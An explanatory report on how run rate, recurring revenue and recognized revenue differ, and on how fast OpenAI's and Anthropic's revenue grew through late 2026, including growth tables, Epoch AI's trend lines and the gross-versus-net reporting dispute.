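# Revenue growth at frontier AI companies compared with earlier enterprise software

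## What do run rate, recurring revenue and recognized revenue measure?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, AI systems that read and write text and increasingly carry out computer work for their users. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Some customers pay a flat monthly fee for an assistant. Others, mostly businesses, pay according to how much their own software uses a model. The makers of AI coding tools, such as Cursor, sell programs that write and edit software, often using a model from one of the two labs. People who study the pace of AI progress watch these companies' revenue because sales show that customers find the AI's work worth paying for, which test scores don't show. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* makes this case and puts the two labs' combined revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year.

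The $100 billion figure is a run rate, as are most headline numbers about AI companies. A run rate can be more than double a fast-growing company's revenue over the past twelve months, so the figure does not mean the two companies took in $100 billion in any year.

### The measures

Recognized revenue is what a company records for a past period under accounting rules, called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in the United States. The company records revenue as it delivers the product or service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a one-year subscription, the seller records $100 in each of the twelve months.

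Run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. The simplest version is last month's revenue times twelve.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day. The term comes from software-as-a-service (SaaS), in which companies rent out software over the internet, usually per user and per month or year. A firm with 500 customers on $1,200 yearly contracts has an ARR of $600,000, even if it signed them all yesterday and has recognized almost no revenue. AI companies and the reporters who cover them often say ARR when they mean run rate. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, for instance, applies the term to both labs.

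The looseness matters because the labs earn both subscription revenue, which is a fixed fee per period, and consumption revenue, which depends on use. The usual unit of use is the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Customers buy tokens mainly through an API, which lets their own software call the model. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, describes the API as the company's largest channel and says its users pay per token with no minimum commitment.

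Suppose a start-up charges customers only for what they use. It makes its first sales in October and earns $1 million that month, $2 million in November and $4 million in December. Its recognized revenue for the year is $7 million. Its run rate on December 31 is $48 million, which is December's $4 million times 12. Its ARR in the strict sense is zero, because no customer has a subscription. All three numbers are correct, and a press release could call any of them "revenue".

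### How the two labs compute their run rates

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the stock market, and its prospectus defines run rate as consumption fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, almost a full year. By this method, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

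Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by consumption. If that share still held in October, the $81 billion run rate annualizes roughly $5 billion that customers paid for four weeks of usage and $1.35 billion that they paid for a month of subscriptions.

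OpenAI has published no comparable definition. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early 2026 that OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, citing a person with direct knowledge of the company's finances. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) gives the multiplier as 12. Thirteen is more likely, since twelve four-week periods cover only 48 weeks. Using 12 would lower the result by only 8%, from the $25 billion that OpenAI then reported to about $23 billion. The length of the window can matter more, since OpenAI's peak week alone would have annualized to about $30 billion, according to GMT8 Press. The two labs also differ in whether they book the whole price of a sale made through a cloud company (gross reporting) or only the share they keep (net reporting), which Axios' *Anthropic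 and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* treats as the biggest difference between their figures.

Annualizing revenue from a short period also magnifies one-off events. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous AI consultant's account to Axios of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. If the story is true, the mistake would have added about $6 billion to a run rate calculated from that month, but only half a billion to the year's revenue. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run rate can swing with holiday usage, that it may count customers whom the company later finds in breach of its usage policies, that nobody outside the company has verified it and that it is not a forecast.

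### Growth multiples and doubling times

Large percentage increases are easy to misread. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300% higher than a year earlier, which makes it 14 times as large, not 13, because the increase is added to the original 100%. A growth multiple, which is revenue at the end of a year divided by revenue at the start, avoids this confusion. A multiple of 3 means revenue tripled.

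Doubling time expresses a growth rate as a duration. For a company whose revenue grows by a multiple m each year, it is 12 × ln 2 / ln m months, where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that triples its revenue every year doubles it about every seven and a half months. For quarterly growth, the formula uses 3 instead of 12. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. Those are quarterly multiples of 2.44 and 1.47, or doubling times of roughly 2.3 and 5.4 months.

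Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. A company might have revenue of $1 million, $3 million, $9 million and $27 million in four successive years. On an ordinary chart, the line gets steeper each year. On a logarithmic chart, it is straight, and its slope shows the growth multiple. If revenue reaches $54 million in the fifth year, the company has added $27 million, more than in any earlier year, so the ordinary chart shows growth accelerating. But the line on the logarithmic chart bends downward, because the multiple has dropped from 3 to 2. Both readings are legitimate, since one is about dollars added and the other about the multiple. People who disagree about whether AI revenue is "slowing" often have different charts in mind.

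### Why run rate runs ahead of the year's revenue

A growing company brings in more revenue in December than in any earlier month. Its December run rate is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than the company's actual revenue for the year. The size of the gap depends only on how fast and how steadily the company grew.

Let the run rate at the start of the year be R, and let it grow exponentially by a multiple m over the year. After a fraction t of the year it stands at R × m^t. The year's revenue is the area under that curve, which comes to R × (m − 1) / ln m. The run rate at the end of the year is R × m. Dividing the first by the second gives

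year's revenue / final run rate = (1 − 1/m) / ln m

| Growth multiple over the year (m) | Doubling time | Year's revenue as a share of the final run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 32 months | 0.88 |
| 2 | 12 months | 0.72 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 0.39 |

At 30% annual growth, a respectable pace for an established software company, run rate and the year's recognized revenue are within about 12% of each other, so the difference rarely matters. At tenfold annual growth, the run rate is two and a half times the year's revenue. Comparing an AI lab's run rate with an older company's recognized revenue therefore favors the lab, and the faster the lab grows, the larger the bias.

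Although a run rate overstates what a growing company earned over the past year, it understates what the company will earn over the next year if growth continues. Revenue over those twelve months will be 1.8 times today's run rate if revenue triples, and 3.9 times if it grows tenfold. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion. It then booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

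### Anthropic's 2025 as a check

The formula assumes perfectly steady growth, which no company has. Anthropic's growth in 2025 is a good test of it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports revenue of $197 million for the last quarter of 2024, which is just under $0.8 billion a year. A growing company's run rate should be somewhat higher at the end of a quarter than its average over the quarter, so a reasonable estimate for the end of 2024 is about $1 billion. Willison quotes Anthropic's own figure for the run rate twelve months later, approximately $9 billion.

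With m = 9, the formula gives a ratio of 0.405, which implies revenue of about $3.6 billion for the year. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), citing the filing, puts Anthropic's actual revenue at $4.6 billion. That is about a quarter more than steady growth between those two endpoints would have produced.

If a company earns more than the formula gives for the same starting and ending run rates, its run rate must have been above the steady path for much of the year, usually because it grew fastest early on. Steady growth would have put Anthropic's run rate at $3 billion at the start of July and $3.6 billion at the end. The actual figure in July was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. On these numbers, the run rate roughly quadrupled in the first half of the year and slightly more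 than doubled in the second.

Quarterly recognized revenue follows the same pattern. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic recognized $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the second quarter at $787 million. Third-quarter revenue was $1.38 billion, and the first and fourth quarters can be found by subtraction. Anthropic was about 12% ahead of the steady path in the first quarter, more than a third ahead in the second and third, and about a fifth ahead in the fourth.

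A single change in the growth rate in July would explain a little over half of the gap. If run rate had grown steadily from $1 billion to $4 billion in the first half of the year, and from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second, the year's revenue would have been about $4.2 billion. The rest of the gap may come from the starting and ending figures. The $1 billion is an estimate, "approximately $9 billion" is a round number, and a 28-day window at the end of December includes Christmas, when offices send fewer requests to their models.

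The same arithmetic works on a single quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Steady growth at that pace implies a run rate of about $49 billion at the end of September, close to the roughly $50 billion reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI's run rate and quarterly revenue cover the same business. For Anthropic, a $17 billion quarter with 47% growth implies a run rate of about $82 billion at the end of September, whereas Ehsan calculates about $71 billion. As in 2025, Anthropic earned more than it would have by growing steadily to its final run rate, and the reason is similar. Much of the increase over the previous quarter came from growth that had already happened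 by early July, and growth within the quarter was slower than 47%.

### Contracts and usage

When customers cut spending, an ARR of $120 million from yearly contracts falls more slowly than a run rate of $120 million from usage fees. Suppose one software company has yearly contracts with renewal dates spread evenly through the year, another charges usage fees with no commitments, and all their customers decide on the same day to cut spending by half. The company with usage fees loses half its monthly revenue at once. The company with contracts loses about 4% in the first month, as one contract in twelve comes up for renewal, and has lost 25% after six months. It has most of a year to cut costs or win the customers back.

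Anthropic's revenue is mostly of the second kind. According to Kahn, its customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to be delivered, less than the $11.6 billion it had booked in the preceding quarter alone. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with minimum spending in exchange for cheaper tokens. Each such deal makes part of Anthropic's run rate more like true ARR.

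Revenue from yearly contracts is firmer than usage fees, but it is a worse measure of how AI is spreading. A contract reflects what the customer expected to need when it signed, and companies routinely pay for software seats that nobody uses, whereas usage fees reflect what customers actually used last month. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November 2026 as two months earlier, and observers knew about the stall within days. With yearly contracts, a similar slowdown in demand could have taken until the next round of renewals to appear in full.

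## How fast has revenue grown at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's run rate rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, a 25-fold increase in just under three years. Anthropic's rose more than 900-fold, from $87 million in January 2024 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled every year until it stalled in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's growth has been much less even. Its run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, but grew only about 9% over August and September combined.

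### The run rates since 2023

The table labels a figure "company" if the lab announced it, "press" if a journalist reported it from unnamed people or investor documents, and "estimate" if an outsider calculated it.

| Date | OpenAI ($ billion) | Kind of source | Anthropic ($ billion) | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2 | company | 0.087 | investor's research |
| Start of 2025 | 6 | company | 1 | company |
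| July–August 2025 | 13 | press | 4 | press |
| End of 2025 | over 20 | company | 9 | company |
| February 2026 | | | 14 | company |
| Around April 1, 2026 | 25 | estimate | 30 | company |
| May 2026 | | | 47 | company |
| End of July 2026 | | | over 65 | press |
| August 2026 | over 40 | estimate | | |
| End of September 2026 | nearly 50 | press | 71 | estimate |
| End of October 2026 | | | 81 | filing |
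| End of November 2026 | 50 | press | | |

Some charts date Anthropic's first $100 million to January 2023, which is a year too early. InterCapital dates the $87 million run rate to January 2024. Epoch AI puts the two labs' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, which leaves $0.1 billion for Anthropic after OpenAI's $2 billion. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Chart-makers probably took a year-end figure labeled "2023" and plotted it at the start of the year. Going from $100 million in January 2023 to $1 billion in January 2025 would mean growing 3.2-fold a year, about as fast as OpenAI. With the correct date, Anthropic grew more than elevenfold in 2024.

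The figures for 2026 vary in quality. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* compiles Anthropic's earlier run rates from the company's own announcements. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) attributes the $65 billion for July to one unnamed person. That figure was well above the $50 billion that Anthropic had told investors to expect by then, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's $25 billion around April 1 is Epoch AI's combined $55 billion for the two companies minus Anthropic's $30 billion.

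Press reports conflict on OpenAI's revenue run rate in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at just under $50 billion, based on documents that investors had received. *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, attributes the gap mainly to different ways of counting revenue. The lower figure fits OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and the run rate was again about $50 billion at the end of November.

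Anthropic's $81 billion figure is better supported. Ehsan reports that Anthropic left the number blank in the first amendment to its prospectus and added it in the second, on November 10. Eight days later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Growth in each stretch

The next table gives the growth multiple between successive revenue figures. The last column converts each multiple to a yearly pace so that periods of different lengths can be compared. For example, a company that doubles its revenue in six months is growing at a yearly pace of 4 times. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the table uses $21 billion, which is Epoch AI's combined figure of $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion.

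| Lab and period | Run rate ($ billion) | Multiple | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 2 to 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI, January to July 2025 | 6 to 13 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | 13 to 21 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI, January to March 2026 | 21 to 25 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, April to September 2026 | 25 to 50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI, October and November 2026 | 50 to 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
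| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.087 to 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic, January to July 2025 | 1 to 4 | 4.0 | about 13 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 4 to 9 | 2.3 | about 6 |
| Anthropic, January to early April 2026 | 9 to 30 | 3.3 | about 100 |
| Anthropic, early April to late May 2026 | 30 to 47 | 1.6 | about 25 |
| Anthropic, late May to July 2026 | 47 to 65 | 1.4 | about 6.5 |
| Anthropic, August and September 2026 | 65 to 71 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
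| Anthropic, October 2026 | 71 to 81 | 1.14 | about 5 |

The yearly paces for the shortest stretches are rough, because moving a date by a week or rounding a figure by a billion dollars changes them a lot. No company could keep up a pace of 100 for a year. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That figure makes sense as a yearly pace, since a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. Literal 80-fold growth in one quarter would have raised the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.

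In those same months Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, at least on the companies' own figures, which count sales through cloud companies differently. About four months earlier, in a December 2025 interview later cited by Fortune (2026), Amodei had said this was perhaps the most likely outcome within a year.

### Revenue by quarter

Recognized revenue is better than run rate for measuring the slowdown, because many run rates have vague dates. Anthropic made its third-quarter results public in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures. OpenAI is still private, so its quarterly figures come from press reports and are more heavily rounded.

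| Quarter | Anthropic revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of previous quarter | OpenAI revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.1 | 1.5 | | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 2.3 | 5.7 | |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's figure for the last quarter of 2025 is its revenue for the year less the first three quarters.

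Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but about as fast as at the end of 2025. The first half of 2026 was unusual because revenue more than doubled in each quarter. The dollar increase in quarterly revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Year-over-year comparisons show almost none of this. Anthropic told prospective investors that third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times what it was a year earlier. The multiple was about 13 for the first quarter and 15 for the second. Each multiple covers four quarters of growth, so one slow quarter barely changes it.

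Profit has not closely tracked revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion. Ehsan reports that almost all of this was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which has little to do with how the business performed. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

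### Epoch AI's trend lines

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, estimates a single growth rate for each lab's revenue. It gathers run rates from company statements and press reports and fits a straight line to them on a logarithmic scale. The line is ln R = a + bt, where R is the run rate and t is time in years, so the yearly growth multiple is e^b.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compares two models of OpenAI's revenue growth, a single line and two connected lines with different slopes. It uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each extra parameter. The data favored two lines, with a break at the end of 2023. Revenue was growing at a pace of 13.8x a year before the break and 3.2x a year after it. Epoch AI drew 5,000 random resamples to test how much these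 rates depended on particular data points. The 90% interval was 3.0 to 3.4 for the later rate and 9.5 to 20 for the earlier one, which is wider because it covers less than a year of fast-changing revenue.

Epoch AI later compared revenue growth at the two companies, using only data from the point when each first reported a run rate of $1 billion. It estimated that revenue multiplied by 3.4 each year at OpenAI (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and by 10 at Anthropic (8 to 12). Straight lines fitted to the logarithm of revenue accounted for 99% of its variation at OpenAI and 98% at Anthropic.

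Those last percentages are weaker evidence of steady growth than they seem. If a company's revenue grows fourfold in one year, threefold in the next and twofold in the third, its growth is slowing, but a straight line through its four year-end figures on a logarithmic chart still accounts for 98% of the variation. When revenue rises this steeply, almost any upward path looks nearly straight on such a chart. A harder test is how well the line predicts revenue after the period it was fitted to.

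OpenAI's run rate stayed close to its trend through September 2026, then fell below it. Starting from $2 billion at the end of 2023 and growing 3.2 times a year, the trend gives $20 billion at the end of 2025, $27 billion at the end of March 2026 and $49 billion at the end of September. The actual figures were about $21 billion, $25 billion and nearly $50 billion. OpenAI fell behind the trend in early 2026 and caught up with a jump in the third quarter. By the end of November, the trend had reached about $60 billion, but OpenAI was still at $50 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. That implies a plan of roughly $62 billion, so OpenAI seems to have been planning to stay close to its old trend.

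The line was less accurate for Anthropic. Epoch AI's central estimate was that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, when each would have a run rate of about $43 billion. Epoch AI also found some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7 times a year after July 2025, which would have delayed the crossing to December 2026. Anthropic's growth then accelerated, and it passed OpenAI around April 2026, when OpenAI's run rate was only about $25 billion. That date was within the 90% interval, which ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI had warned that its intervals reflected only statistical noise in the data and were not full forecasts.

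The companies' own forecasts were less accurate. Epoch AI cited press reports that Anthropic projected growth of 4 times or less for 2026, but Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months.

The third-quarter slowdown looks milder when Anthropic is compared with its own trend, a tenfold yearly rise from $1 billion at the end of 2024. That trend reaches $38 billion at the end of July 2026, when Anthropic was at $65 billion, and $68 billion at the end of October, when Anthropic was at $81 billion. Anthropic was still above the trend in October, but its lead had shrunk from about 70% to about 20%.

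### The two labs combined

Epoch AI adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together so that customers switching between them don't affect the measured growth. When a customer moves $1 million of yearly spending from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's growth rises and OpenAI's falls, but total spending on AI stays the same.

| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Implied yearly multiple since the previous date |
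|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5 |

The 7.5 figure is a yearly rate, calculated from combined revenue growing 3.5 times in about seven and a half months. Growth slowed during that period. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. Epoch AI noted this but warned that the dates and figures were too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

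Some of the acceleration in the table comes from combining two companies that grow at different rates. Suppose OpenAI had started 2024 at $2 billion and grown exactly 3.2 times every year, while Anthropic had started at $0.1 billion and grown exactly tenfold. Neither company's growth would have accelerated, but their combined revenue would have grown 3.5 times in 2024, 4.1 times in 2025 and 5.4 times in 2026, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. We would therefore expect the combined growth multiple to rise from about 3 to about 5 even if nothing had changed at either lab. The surge in the first half of 2026 was well beyond what this effect would produce.

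Epoch AI suggests that the surge may have come from better coding agents, which are programs that write and test software with little supervision. Around the time Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, these agents may have become good enough for many more companies to want them. OpenAI had a similar surge after it launched ChatGPT, with revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024.

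More recent figures give a slower pace. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both October and November, so the two labs' combined run rate at the end of October was about $131 billion. That is 4.4 times the figure at the start of the year, equivalent to growing 5.9 times over a full year. Since August, the annualized multiple has been about 3. If neither lab grew in November and December, their combined run rate would still end 2026 at 4.4 times its starting level, only slightly below the multiple for 2025.

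The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out money that customers move to other AI companies, such as Google. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing that Google's newest model is gaining market share.

### The third quarter of 2026

In the second quarter, the two labs together added about $7.8 billion of quarterly revenue, $1 billion of it from OpenAI. In the third, they added $8.7 billion, $3.3 billion of it from OpenAI. Their combined quarterly revenue grew by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. So part of Anthropic's slowdown reflects a shift in added revenue toward OpenAI, but the two labs' combined growth also slowed.

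Even Anthropic's 47% growth overstates how much its revenue rose from month to month during the quarter. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated monthly revenue from the quarterly totals and concluded that Anthropic barely grew from July to September. The run rates support this, since $65 billion corresponds to about $5.5 billion of revenue in July and $71 billion to about $5.8 billion in September. Subtracting these from the quarterly total leaves $5.6 billion for August, almost the same daily revenue as in July.

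Competition is the most common explanation. Huxiu notes that OpenAI released a new model in July that was stronger in some uses, while two important Anthropic customers, Meta and Microsoft, began to rely more on their own AI tools. Chinese developers were competing on price by offering open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's results fit this account. The Information attributes its rebound to demand for its more recent models and its enterprise products, and Mills reported that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter.

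According to Huxiu, Anthropic also chose to give up some revenue by restricting sales connected with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Huxiu does not estimate how much revenue Anthropic lost.

SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch article, says that both labs cut their API prices roughly in half and that, according to Anthropic's filing, price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. If that is right, Anthropic would have grown by 52% in the quarter without the cuts, instead of 47%. Growth in the previous quarter was 144%, so lower prices alone explain little of the slowdown.

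Another possibility is that the heaviest users stopped increasing their budgets. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks AI purchases at more than 85,000 US businesses. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the top 1% of these businesses peaked in July. According to SnipVote's digest, growth in AI spending fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September, even though customers kept using more tokens. This closely matches Anthropic's flat August, but OpenAI's run rate was still climbing toward $50 billion. Ramp's customers are only a sample of American businesses, and both labs also sell to consumers and to companies abroad.

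These explanations overlap, and nobody outside the companies has the data to separate them. For example, a large customer that moves routine work to a cheaper model after a price war could fit nearly all of them.

In October the labs swapped places again. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in one month, while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November. Landymore writes that people at OpenAI attribute the stall to existing customers not increasing their spending. Forlini also cites the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, which several early testers publicly disliked. But that model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain October's flat revenue.

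Anthropic was still telling investors in mid-October that it expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report that Huxiu cites. Its run rate would have to grow from $81 billion by 36% in November and December to reach that figure. Two more months like October would take it to about $105 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

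## Are the two companies' figures sound and comparable?

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's around April 2026, but the gap was only about $5 billion. Anthropic counts as revenue the full price of Claude sold through a cloud company such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of many such sales, so Anthropic might not have been ahead if both had used the same method.

### Gross and net reporting

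Suppose a bank buys $100 worth of Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue and no expense. Anthropic ends up with the same $80 either way, but its revenue looks 25% higher under gross reporting.

Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue, how much a seller books depends on whether it is a principal or an agent. A principal controls the product before the customer gets it and books the full price, while an agent arranges for someone else to supply the product and books only its fee. To decide which it is, accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the product, who sets the price and who loses money if it goes unsold.

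AI models sold through a cloud company are hard to classify under this test. The lab built the model, but the cloud company holds the customer's account, bills the customer and often runs the model on its own computers. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the regulator. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI considers the net figure more accurate.

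### The dispute over $8 billion

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high. According to Morningstar, she argued that Anthropic's revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google inflated the figure. Anthropic responds that it is the principal in these sales, so the full price is its revenue.

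The same month, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a figure of $8 billion, but this was the most that OpenAI would add to its own run rate if it counted revenue gross, according to a source. Later in the year, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6% to 10%.

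The table applies each correction to the run rates of April and October. The October columns are based on the assumption that the corrections grew in proportion to revenue.

| Method ($ billion) | Anthropic, April | OpenAI, April | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 30 | 25 | 81 | 50 |
| Both net, using Axios's source | 27–28 | 25 | 73–76 | 50 |
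| Both net, using Dresser's memo | 22 | 25 | 59 | 50 |
| Both gross, using Albergotti's source | 30 | up to 33 | 81 | up to 66 |

In April the ranking depended on whom you believed. By October Anthropic was ahead on every version.

The estimates for Anthropic imply very different deals with the cloud companies. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the cloud companies' cuts total 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue, they keep roughly 15 to 25 cents of each dollar sold this way. The companies would have to keep about 67 cents of each dollar for their cuts to total $8 billion out of $30 billion.

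A cut of 67 cents would be unusually high for a company that only handles the sale, but it is close to OpenAI's terms. Albergotti's sources said OpenAI gets 20 cents of each dollar customers spend on its models through a cloud partner, which leaves the partner 80 cents. Dresser may have assumed that Anthropic had a similar deal, but the terms could easily differ, since a cloud company that also pays to run the model will want a much larger share. Axios's range looks more plausible for Anthropic, although it comes from one unnamed person.

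The $8 billion for OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with its audited accounts. Cape Fear Advisors cite accounts showing that OpenAI's revenue from Microsoft was $303 million for all of 2025. If that was OpenAI's whole 20% share of customer spending, customers spent only about $1.5 billion on its models through Microsoft that year, and gross reporting would have added $1.2 billion. Either those sales rose enormously in early 2026, or OpenAI records much of its share somewhere other than revenue.

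The dispute matters much less for growth rates. If a lab makes the same share of its sales through cloud companies every year, its gross and net revenue grow at the same rate. Even if Anthropic had gone from no cloud sales to its present share during 2026, a 6–10% effect would mean that gross reporting exaggerated its growth multiple by 6–11%. Its run rate grew ninefold in ten months, so the net multiple would still have been at least eight.

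### What Anthropic's filing settles

Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the company books cloud-marketplace sales gross, as *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out the day the prospectus appeared. In the spring, a PitchBook analyst had told Morningstar that neither lab was reporting "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". The annual accounts in the prospectus are audited, so Anthropic's auditor has accepted its gross reporting, at least.

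Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose how much the company pays each cloud company or how much it earns through each, so outsiders can't calculate its net revenue. They also want AI companies to publish how many tokens they process and what they earn per token, using a common definition, much as oil producers report barrels and prices.

Approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is not an endorsement either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff do question companies in writing, though, and Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that their review would focus partly on the principal-agent question. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business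 days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters can be specific. In SpaceX's correspondence, published in July, SEC staff asked whether the company should have filed its computing contract with Anthropic.

### Testing run rates against booked revenue

A simple way to check a run rate is to compare it with a quarter's recognized revenue multiplied by four. If the company is growing, that figure should fall between a run rate from early in the quarter or before it and one from around its end or later. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, which is between its run rates for July and October.

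| Lab and quarter of 2026 | Revenue × 4 ($ billion) | Earlier run rate | Later run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | 18.9 | 9 (end of 2025) | 30 (early April) |
| Anthropic, second | 46.2 | 30 (early April) | 65 (end of July) |
| Anthropic, third | 67.8 | 65 (end of July) | 81 (end of October) |
| OpenAI, first | 22.8 | 21 (end of 2025) | 25 (around April 1) |
| OpenAI, second | 26.8 | 25 (around April 1) | over 40 (August) |
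| OpenAI, third | 40 | 25 (around April 1) | nearly 50 (end of September) |

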